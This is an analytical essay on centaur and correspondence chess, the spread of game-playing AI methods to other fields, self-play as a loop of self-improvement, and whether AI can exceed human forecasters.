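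Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) studied conventional, centaur and engine-only chess tournaments and found, much as Kasparov had, that the abilities that made someone good at centaur chess were unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. A grandmaster may be too ready to overrule the engine, while an amateur who has spent years testing engines knows when to distrust them. But few elite players took freestyle seriously, and Nickel remarks that the masters who did enter often knew little about computers. The best grandmasters might have done better with practice.

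### What the person contributed

In centaur chess, where a person plays with an engine's help, good players decided what the engine should calculate and for how long, rather than trying to out-calculate it. They also prepared openings against particular opponents, and when two engines gave different assessments of a position, they had both search deeper.

A game from a 2014 freestyle tournament shows how useful a second engine could be. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check, but several engines rated the resulting position a draw. He trusted them and chose a move that led to an equal endgame. His opponent, William Fuller, was running Komodo during the game and saw it find how strong the check was. In later tests on an ordinary computer, Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the win and Komodo about seven, while Houdini took 80 minutes to rate Black even slightly better.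 A player who knew which engine to trust could have won the game.

Involving a person also had disadvantages. People made mistakes when entering moves and used up time on the clock. An unattended engine could calculate without interruption while its opponent was thinking.

As engines improved, the person had less to do. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen points out that serious disagreements between the best programs became harder to find. It also became harder to know which program to trust, because none had an obvious weakness such as Deep Blue's supposed trouble with blocked pawns.

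### Did people become useless in 2013?

People often say that the human half of a centaur became useless around 2013. The date may come from Cowen's November 2013 post about a discussion on a computer chess forum. Some players there suggested that people no longer helped in games of about 90 minutes, which Cowen reported as a possibility that needed systematic testing. The same players thought that people still helped when they had a day or so for each move.

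A few months later, Nickel directed a tournament that tested the idea fairly directly. Its 30 participants had 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move, and before each round they chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against unattended engines.

| Centaurs' color | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
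| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56% corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. The centaurs had the advantage of playing White more often, and giving the two colors equal weight reduces the lead to about 30 points. If the two groups were equally strong, chance would give the centaurs a surplus of wins this large about once in 20 tries. The lead may also have come partly from hardware, since a centaur could use several computers at once. Against a private engine running on unusually powerful machines, the centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22.

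People were probably still slightly useful at this speed in early 2014, mainly in exploiting an opening advantage with White. The engines playing alone also had some human help, because people had chosen their hardware and prepared their opening books.

The centaurs' earlier superiority is also less certain than the tournament results suggest. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade games from the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008 and a similar number of engine-only performances from the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's moves. But when he ranked performances by average error, the teams did slightly worse than the engines, mostly because of one set of engine matches, which were played with more time than the freestyle games.

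Other observers describe a gradual decline. Chow (2010) already wrote in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* that the amount a person could contribute "keeps shrinking". The writer Gwern uses the word "ultrahuman" for a stage beyond superhuman, at which no person working with the machine can improve its results. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that he put the start of this stage in chess between 2011 and 2020. A range is more defensible than a single year because the date depends on the time limit. In games lasting a minute or less, people stopped being useful long before 2013, but in the slowest form of chess they remained useful for several more years.

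### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win such games by doing more research than his opponents. In one, a respected opening book recommended castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Engines of the time rated it highly, but the defender could block the position and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he could win, though the win was too many moves ahead for the engines to find. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a prepared move that seemed at first to lose a piece.

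Edwards became world champion in 2022, but by then this kind of win had almost disappeared. In one game of the final, his plan required luring an enemy pawn three squares forward, and the first square took him 37 moves. He believed he could force the second, but not before his opponent could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. He tried another plan, and the game was still drawn.

| World championship final | Wins in ordinary play | Champion |
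|---|---|---|
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 1 in 120 games | Jon Edwards |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 0 in 136 games | Ten players shared the title |
| 34th, began December 2024 | 0 in the 54% of games finished by August 2026 | Undecided |

The figure for the 32nd final comes from The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). It leaves out the games of a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all of them, and a blunder that Edwards's opponent made by entering the wrong move. Edwards owed his two wins to these accidents. For the 33rd final, Tani counts 126 draws and ten wins in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). All ten wins came about because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. In the next year's report of the same title (2026), Tani adds that every finished game of the 34th final has "unfortunately" been a draw.

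Organizers are looking for ways to separate the players. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, writes that around 98% of games in many tournaments are draws and announces a trial of a new scoring system. A win counts 5–0, and a draw can count 3–1 in favor of the player who ends with more material.

These draws are weaker evidence about centaurs than they seem. Both sides have a person and an engine, so the games don't compare a team with a machine alone. Chess is also probably a draw if both sides play well. If an engine already plays well enough never to lose, even a partner with perfect judgment couldn't improve its results against an equally careful opponent. The draws show that a person's effort no longer changes the result, but not whether a person ever finds a better move. A stronger test would match teams against unattended engines on the same hardware, starting from unbalanced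 positions, as engine championships do to avoid frequent draws. No one seems to have done this at correspondence speed.

### When does a second opinion help?

Outside chess, researchers can often measure the person, the machine and the team separately. Suppose the person accepts the machine's answer except in some cases, where the person overrules it. Then

team accuracy = m + r × (p − q)

where m is the machine's accuracy over all cases, r is the share of cases in which the person overrules it, and p and q are the accuracy of the person and the machine in those particular cases. Say the machine is right 90% of the time and the person overrules it in 10% of cases. If the machine would have been right in 60% of those and the person is right in 80%, the team reaches 92%. If the person is right in only 50%, the team falls to 89%. So someone who is much worse than the machine overall can still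 help, but only by choosing the right moments to disagree.

When the machine is the stronger partner, adding a person usually doesn't help. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone. Teams did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

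In one of the experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Apparently, the people identifying birds knew enough to tell when to ignore the AI, and the people judging reviews did not.

In most of these experiments, people chose among given answers. Teams did better at tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, too few to be sure of a gain. Unlike the freestyle players, the participants rarely had long experience with the system they used.

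Newer studies with language models have had similar results. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference sources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Members of the public did much worse. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), language models given full descriptions of ten medical situations named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who worked through the same situations by chatting with the models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Part of the gap therefore comes from poor communication between people and models, which better interfaces could improve. The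 models in both studies are well behind today's best. A stronger model would give its users better advice but leave them fewer mistakes to correct.

### Is the team the right thing to compare?

A person working with an AI can copy its answer, so in principle the pair never has to do worse than the AI alone. But if being able to copy makes the pair as intelligent as the AI, that would be true however capable the AI became and however little the person understood. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* mocks this argument by asking whether a person standing on top of a train is in some sense larger than the train. In practice, people don't copy reliably, which is why so many pairs in the meta-analysis did worse than the AI alone.

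Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to the limited speed of human thought, which they consider irrelevant to most work. Correspondence chess supports them to some extent, since people stayed useful longest where they had the most time, but eventually even weeks per move were not enough. Engines also have advantages other than speed. In Shin Jin-seo's Go match against KataGo, Morse thought Shin calculated better but the machine had better judgment.

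A better reason to keep a person involved is that a machine can make the same mistake repeatedly. In 2023, even a weak amateur who knew about the ring attack could have warned of it in time, so that the person and KataGo together would have been stronger than KataGo alone. A person can help in this way only while the machine has flaws that people can recognize, and someone has to discover those flaws first.

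Judging a team by its moves also leaves out what people decided beforehand. Edwards, not his engines, chose to enter a championship and decided that winning it was worth thousands of hours. People chose the game, the programs and the goal, and they could stop at any time. Narayanan and Kapoor care more about this kind of control than about who finds the best move, and they expect a growing share of human work to be specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

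People can keep that role after they have stopped improving the machine's answers, but chess does not test how well they would perform it. A chess player's goal is simple, and it is easy to see afterward whether the engine achieved it. The goal is much harder to state, and the result much harder to check, when someone asks an AI to run a company. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a person who has to approve every decision tends either to approve them without real scrutiny or to lose out to a less careful competitor. Freestyle players already faced a small version of that competitive disadvantage in 2014, because an unattended engine could use the time they spent checking moves to calculate further.

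## Did superiority at one task spread to others or feed on itself?

No game-playing program got better at anything else by winning its game. Some of the programs' methods spread, first to other games and later to mathematics and language models. Self-play let programs improve themselves, but only at their own game, and each gain took more training than the last.

### The trained program

A trained Go network cannot play chess, even badly. Its inputs describe black and white stones on 361 points, so they cannot represent a bishop, and none of its outputs corresponds to a bishop's move.

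Even a small change of rules can make AlphaZero play worse. Its search applies the rules exactly, so if a programmer edits them, the program will still make legal moves. But its network was trained to evaluate positions under the old rules, so it will steer toward positions that are no longer good. In 2020, DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik tested nine variants of chess, including one without castling, and trained a separate AlphaZero for each. KataGo can handle several board sizes and rule sets, but only because its developers varied them during training.

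*The Othello AI Arena* (Kim, 2025) proposes a test of this kind of adaptation. A program gets about 60 seconds to study an altered version of the board game Othello and devise a strategy. Some squares may be blocked, or the goal may be reversed so that the player with the fewest pieces wins. A network trained on ordinary Othello would mistake many bad positions in the reversed game for good ones, and good ones for bad. Kim's sample program plays about 3,000 practice games in its minute. A person learns far more from each game, needing only three or four to grasp the rules and play reasonably well, but takes longer to play them.

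### The algorithm

The same algorithm can learn several games. AlphaZero started from random play in each of chess, Go and shogi, so nothing it learned at one game helped it with the next. DeepMind's published matches covered only those three games, though Hassabis writes that AlphaZero taught itself to master any two-player game of perfect information.

AlphaZero also needed an exact simulator of each game to look ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned its own. One part of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how those numbers will change after a move, and a third estimates which moves are promising and who will win. The search looks ahead using the predicted numbers instead of a real board. The blog post *LLMs and path autonomy* says that MuZero matched AlphaZero without ever being given the rules, although the game software still told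 MuZero which moves were legal in the current position and who had won. MuZero also learned to play 57 Atari video games, again with separate training for each.

Poker needed different methods from chess and Go until 2023, when DeepMind published Student of Games, a single algorithm that can learn all three, as well as the detective game Scotland Yard. It was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

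### The laboratory and its methods

AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving mathematical theorems, is the clearest case of a method spreading beyond games. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Proving a theorem in Lean is like a one-player game in which the position is what remains to be proved, a move is one step of the proof, and the player wins when nothing remains. AlphaProof uses a language model to suggest steps and a search like AlphaZero's to explore them, then trains on the proofs it finds.

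At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get nine hours in total. A year later, a version of DeepMind's language model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard. Hassabis says Gemini's approach was "inspired by AlphaGo", a looser connection to AlphaGo than AlphaProof has.

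AlphaFold has much less in common with AlphaGo. It does not search through moves or play against itself, and its comparison of related proteins has no counterpart in AlphaGo. DeepMind mainly carried over people, money and confidence. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper, and Google paid for both projects. Hassabis says he knew "the moment we won the match in Seoul" that the technology was ready for science. The Go match may well have sped up AlphaFold's creation, but a laboratory that had never worked on Go could in principle have built it.

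Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, links poker programs to today's "reasoning" models. In a 2024 TED talk, he recalled that the poker program Claudico, which lost to professionals in 2015, acted almost instantly, while its opponents stopped to think about hard decisions. He said that giving a program about 20 seconds to compute improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer would have. Brown joined OpenAI in 2023, saying he wanted to make such methods general, and worked on o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers.

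Libratus and o1 are both built on the idea that extra calculation at the moment of decision can replace a great deal of training, but they calculate differently. Libratus computed an approximate equilibrium from the exact rules of poker, while o1 writes out a chain of reasoning and learned by trial and error which chains lead to correct answers. Researchers at Google had already shown in 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, so reasoning models would probably have appeared without poker.

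### How well do general-purpose models play chess?

The best general-purpose models now play chess about as well as strong club players. In mid-November 2026, the online leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* put Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models, with an estimated international rating of 2132. That rating is very uncertain because it comes from only 13 games. GPT-6 Astra was at 1763 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1652. A player rated 2132 should score about 2 points in 100 games against Carlsen, and 1 point in about 8,000 games against an engine rated 3700.

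Language models have improved quickly at chess. *ChessArena* tested 13 earlier models and found that none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model, OpenAI's o3, was rated about 758. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 1511 on the LLM Chess leaderboard, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) compares models with people on newly generated positions. Five players rated from 1700 to 2400 each tried 20 puzzles and found the best move in 40% to 75% of them. When the test came out in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40% on the full set. The models that now lead the chess ratings were released later.

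A better general model is not always a better chess player. The leaderboard rates GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at about 500 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, barely above a program that moves at random. It rates one version of GPT-3.5, from 2023, at 1643. Yet *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-5.5 fifth of 39 models in a much broader test of ten games. The older model had probably learned from many chess records, and GPT-5.5 may have lost games through illegal moves, since about 3% of its first attempts were illegal.

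Training language models on chess can make them much better at it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630, grandmaster strength, for one such model. Researchers can also attach a narrow system to a language model. Princeton's Queen, which combines a small language model with a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, is rated 2697. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), Leela's network is rated 2987 alone, while the language model without it is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen can explain its moves in words, but its chess skill comes from the engine. Hassabis expects future general systems to use narrow ones in a similar way, for example by calling AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure.

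### Go and poker

There is less evidence about Go. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) tested models on choosing moves in 1,000 positions. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 34.3% of the time, while a language model trained on Go was right nearly 2.6 times as often. The Go-trained model did as well as comparable models on general reasoning tests, so learning Go did not seem to harm its other abilities. The researchers call its skill comparable to a professional's, but picking good moves in separate positions is easier than playing a whole game without a serious mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind today's models, and no match between a current general-purpose model and a Go professional seems to have been published.

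At poker, the models have mostly played each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, on which ten models from February 2026 or earlier played 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. The platform dealt every hand twice with the seats swapped, so that both models got the same cards. Here are some of the results, next to the same models' chess ratings.

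| Model | Chess rating within the group | Poker winnings, big blinds a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 0.05 |
| o3 | 1009 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 0.18 |

The chess ratings set the weakest model at zero, so they can't be compared with human ratings. The best model at chess came eighth of ten at poker. Across nine of the models, the rank correlation between the two games is about 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order in both. Nine models is a small sample, but such a weak correlation is striking for models that are supposed to have general ability.

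GPT-5 mini would have lost less by folding every hand, which loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand. GPT-5.2's winnings against opponents that weak do not show how it would do against professionals or a program like Libratus.

The newest models look more consistent across games. In Plomecka and colleagues' ranking from November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 63 Elo points across ten games, including chess, checkers, bargaining and a word game, but the poker results stop in early October, before Carbon's release. Models of similar overall strength also still differ in which games they play best. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same overall rating in an earlier ranking, but Sol won their poker match 118–82, while Opus won at every board game except chess.

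General-purpose models can also learn a new game with far less practice than AlphaZero needed. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially with practice. AlphaZero would still have been playing almost at random after ten games.

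### Why a small program can beat a huge one

KataGo's largest networks take up less than a gigabyte. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), well over a thousand times as many as KataGo. Companies do not publish the sizes of the leading closed models. KataGo is far stronger at Go than language models because it trained only on Go and adds a search with exact rules. Language models usually play without such a search. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says that they rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow down the moves they consider, as people do.

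Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialized systems will always have this kind of advantage. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem, and add that a system with limited resources does better when it divides them among fewer tasks. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. Real tasks often have a lot in common, so training on one can help with another. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much strength a general model has to give up. In chess and Go, general models clearly give up a lot, at least without special training.

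### Self-play as a loop

Self-play is a form of self-improvement, because the network and the search keep improving each other. Silver and Hassabis's published timeline of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, together with the ratings of the earlier programs it passed, shows roughly how fast it improved.

| Period | Rating at the end | Gain per day | Gain per doubling of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 days | About 3,739 | More than 1,200 | – |
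| Days 3 to 21 | About 4,858 | 62 | 399 |
| Days 21 to 40 | 5,185 | 17 | 352 |

AlphaGo Zero kept improving, but its daily gain fell sharply. Each doubling of training time produced about the same improvement, so each equal step took about twice as much computation as the one before.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones found a similar pattern in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. He trained programs by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. He also found that a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, the same kind of trade-off that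 Brown had noticed in poker.

The self-play loop improved AlphaGo Zero's play but not its chips, the size of its network or the way it learned from each game, so its gains did not speed up. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is skilled at designing machines. AlphaGo Zero also had less to correct as training went on, because its network already predicted most of the moves that the search would choose.

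In chess, draws also limit how large a rating lead can get. A program that wins 2 games in 100 against a strong opponent and draws the rest leads by only 7 Elo points, however much better it evaluates positions.

KataGo has kept improving for much longer, through a public training run to which volunteers have contributed computing power since 2020. But people supplied much of what made this possible, including larger networks, new network designs and training positions aimed at known weaknesses.

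DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs, comes closer to the loop that Good had in mind. Hassabis compares it to AlphaGo's search for the best move and says it found a new way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one part of Gemini's training, cutting total training time by 1%. This is a small but real example of AI speeding up AI development. Language models have since taken over more of the programming at AI companies, so if progress in AI does start to compound, they are a more likely cause than any game program.

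### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into intelligence might be enough. Hanson expected general ability to require a great many tools and pieces of knowledge, which different groups would develop and share, so no project would get far ahead.

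They took up the argument again in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky pointed out that a simple design had within days surpassed everything people knew about Go, without studying any human games. He took this as evidence that a good design can replace a large store of accumulated knowledge. He admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo, because progress had been even faster than he expected.

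Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that computer scientists had often seen a general method beat specialized ones in one area. He wanted to know how many such methods general intelligence would require and how much each would contribute, and one success, however impressive, hardly changes the answer.

Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence about general intelligence. It didn't need human knowledge because it had a perfect simulator of Go and could play millions of games, and most real tasks offer neither. Language models, by contrast, learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But they support Yudkowsky's view that one fairly simple design can achieve a lot, because much the same training method now produces models that write, program and do mathematics.

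So far, no project has pulled away from the others, as Yudkowsky feared one would. Other groups had reproduced AlphaZero's method by 2019, and KataGo soon did so with much less computing power. In Plomecka and colleagues' ranking, the top four general-purpose models come from three companies, and the first model's expected score against the fourth is only about 65%. This doesn't settle what would happen if an AI could do AI research better than people, which was Yudkowsky's main worry.

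### What the owners gained

Winning at games earned the systems' owners very little directly. Plaat notes that the million-dollar prize for beating Lee Sedol went to charity. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

The victories did more for DeepMind's reputation. More than 200 million people watched the match against Lee Sedol, according to Hassabis, and DeepMind became one of the best-known AI laboratories in the world. But AlphaGo also helped DeepMind's competitors. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called it China's "Sputnik moment" because it persuaded many people there to invest in AI.

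The methods and the people behind them were worth more than the programs. Sandholm founded Strategy Robot to apply his poker research to military planning, and the US Army gave the company a contract worth up to $10 million. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. AlphaFold also led to Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that received $82.5 million in advance from Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024 and raised $600 million from investors in 2025.

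## Are most real-world tasks like chess?

Nobody has counted how many real tasks resemble chess, so the claim that most do not is a judgment. Skeptics who hold this view have made two testable predictions, one about forecasting and one about persuasion. As of December 2026, AI forecasters roughly match the best human forecasters but have not clearly surpassed them, and nobody has fully tested the prediction about persuasion. Meanwhile, AI has helped settle famous mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for generations.

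### Three reasons people fall short

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that chess is unusual in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In slides for a talk based on it, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds. Chess players are limited by computation, because they know the rules and the goal but can't examine enough moves. Writers face an intrinsic limit, presumably because a text can only be as good as its readers find it, so a cleverer writer soon has little left to gain. Medical researchers are limited by knowledge, because however hard they think, they can't be sure what a new drug will do in the body until someone takes it.

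More computing power can overcome a limit on computation, but it doesn't supply missing facts or change what readers like. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are limited by computation the way chess is. They also think games are misleading about the value of speed, since thinking faster matters little in most work. They argue that in many fields much of the error is irreducible, meaning that no predictor could remove it, because outcomes are partly random. They believe people are already close to that limit in forecasting and persuasion.

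The three kinds of limit can be hard to tell apart in advance. AlphaFold showed that the protein sequences and structures biologists had already collected contained enough information to predict the shapes of many other proteins. Biologists had lacked a way to extract that information, which is closer to a limit of computation. Before AlphaFold, the problem looked like missing knowledge, because they had to measure each new shape in a laboratory. Parts of medical research may also turn out to need better ways to extract information from existing data, though a drug trial supplies facts that no existing database contains.

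### Hours for AlphaZero, decades for cars

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve through a loop in which better performance yields better data, which further improves performance. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero and more than two decades for the cars. AlphaZero's mistakes in practice games were harmless, but a driving mistake can kill someone, so developers could give each new version of the cars only a little more freedom than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organizations, such as drug trials and new economic policies.

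Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project reply that learning to drive doesn't inherently take decades, since a teenager can do it in a few months of irregular practice. AI has needed so long because it learns little from each mile. They see no reason why future systems should stay that inefficient, or stop improving once they learn as efficiently as people.

This is a good answer about learning to drive, but a company also has to prove that its cars are safe. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of going 250 million miles without a death, so a company would need roughly that many miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet was no worse. A more intelligent program would need just as many. Minor crashes are more common and can provide evidence sooner,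 but the cars still have to drive on real roads. We let teenagers drive after a short test only because we have long experience of how people drive.

### What the conquered tasks have in common

Machines have surpassed people most clearly at tasks with a definite score, trials that take few resources, and either an exact simulator or a large collection of examples.

| Task | How to judge an attempt | What a program can learn from |
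|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Result of the game | Unlimited self-play under exact rules |
| Poker | Winnings over thousands of hands | Unlimited self-play under exact rules |
| Protein structure | Comparison with a laboratory measurement | About 170,000 measured structures by 2020 |
| Mathematical proof | Check of every step | Existing mathematics and its own checked attempts |
| Driving | Safety over millions of miles | Road driving and imperfect simulators |
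| Political forecasting | Comparison with events, often months later | Past events and news |
| Drug development | Patients' health, often years later | Earlier experiments and trials |

Poker and protein structure prediction are not much like chess. The result of a single poker hand is almost no evidence of skill, and no exact simulator of protein folding is fast enough to be useful. But the programs for both had plenty of scored examples, from simulated hands in poker and from decades of laboratory work on proteins. Diplomacy most obviously lacks such a supply, and it is the only one of these games at which machines have not clearly surpassed the best people.

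Machines can therefore master tasks that don't look like board games, and people can sometimes create the missing examples. The software developer Steve Newman argues in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Am I Stronger Yet?) that more and more problems are starting to look like chess. He starts with arithmetic, where a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The gap in chess is far smaller, because chess also rewards a feel for complex patterns, which brains are reasonably good at. Newman thinks language models caught up with people on tests such as the bar exam much as engines did at chess, by using speed and a vast memory to make up for judgment that was not obviously better than a person's.

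Newman wrote in 2025 that it was getting harder to find measurable tasks at which people still beat machines. The remaining tasks were mostly hard to measure, such as raising a child or running a company. He did not know whether machines would master these a little later or would first need another breakthrough. Newman recounts in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* that Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from this pattern. They argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles real professional work. Lawyers aren't employed to answer exam questions, so a list of the tests a machine has passed overstates how much of a lawyer's job it can do.

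### Is the limit at the human level?

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the error that remains even if the forecaster knows the true probability q, and (p − q)² is the error added when the forecast p differs from q. Suppose q is 0.3 and the forecaster says 0.4. The average error is 0.21 + 0.01, or 0.22, and perfect knowledge of q would only reduce it to 0.21. So people can be wrong often and still be close to the best possible result.

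But q depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose these events are an equal mixture of some with a 10% chance and others with a 50% chance. Someone who can tell them apart will have an average error of (0.09 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.17, so part of the error that seemed irreducible came from not being able to tell them apart. A high error rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people are near the limit, just as the luck in poker didn't show that professionals were.

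Some tasks have a low ceiling for any intelligence. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* identifies such tasks using chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an uncertainty doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely extends a forecast by only a little over three days. This limits people and machines alike, but we can't infer from it how close people already are to the limit.

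Alexander and his co-authors argue that nothing limits forecasting to the human level. There is no single human level, since the best forecaster in a city will usually beat the best in a village. The best performance has also kept improving. From the 1980s on, the psychologist Philip Tetlock measured the accuracy of people's predictions, and he eventually identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better than earlier experts. Better ways of combining forecasts came later. Anyone who had taken the best performance of 1980 for the limit would have been wrong. They compare this mistake to concluding that the speed of light is 25 miles an hour because the fastest person runs at that speed.

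Their argument makes it unlikely that today's record is the limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. They concede that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may have little room for improvement.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that machines win mainly through speed. Experts had years to work on protein structure prediction and on unproved theorems, it points out, and machines still did better. This is a reasonable objection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both tasks were limited by computation in a broader sense than speed. But if we classify every task as computational once machines master it, nothing could disprove the claim that few tasks are computational. Their two predictions are valuable because they named the tasks beforehand.

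### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are most confident that it will not outperform teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. An AI that beat the public or tied with the best team would not refute their prediction.

The forecasting website Metaculus has run the most direct test, in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots predict the same events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' scores, where 0 is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

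| Season | Bot team's score | Were the professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots almost closed a large gap within about a year. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the bots could be anywhere from about six points worse than the professionals to about six points better. In the individual ranking, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots have caught up.

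Other evidence of a tie is weaker. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI system's results were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench, a widely used test. But the system was tested on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's studies and other research, warns that in such tests, answers can leak into the material the system reads.

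In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had matched superforecasters on questions whose answers were still unknown. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions.

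Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says the people in the 2024 round worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better by discussing questions in teams. The company has an interest in the result, but its objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams.

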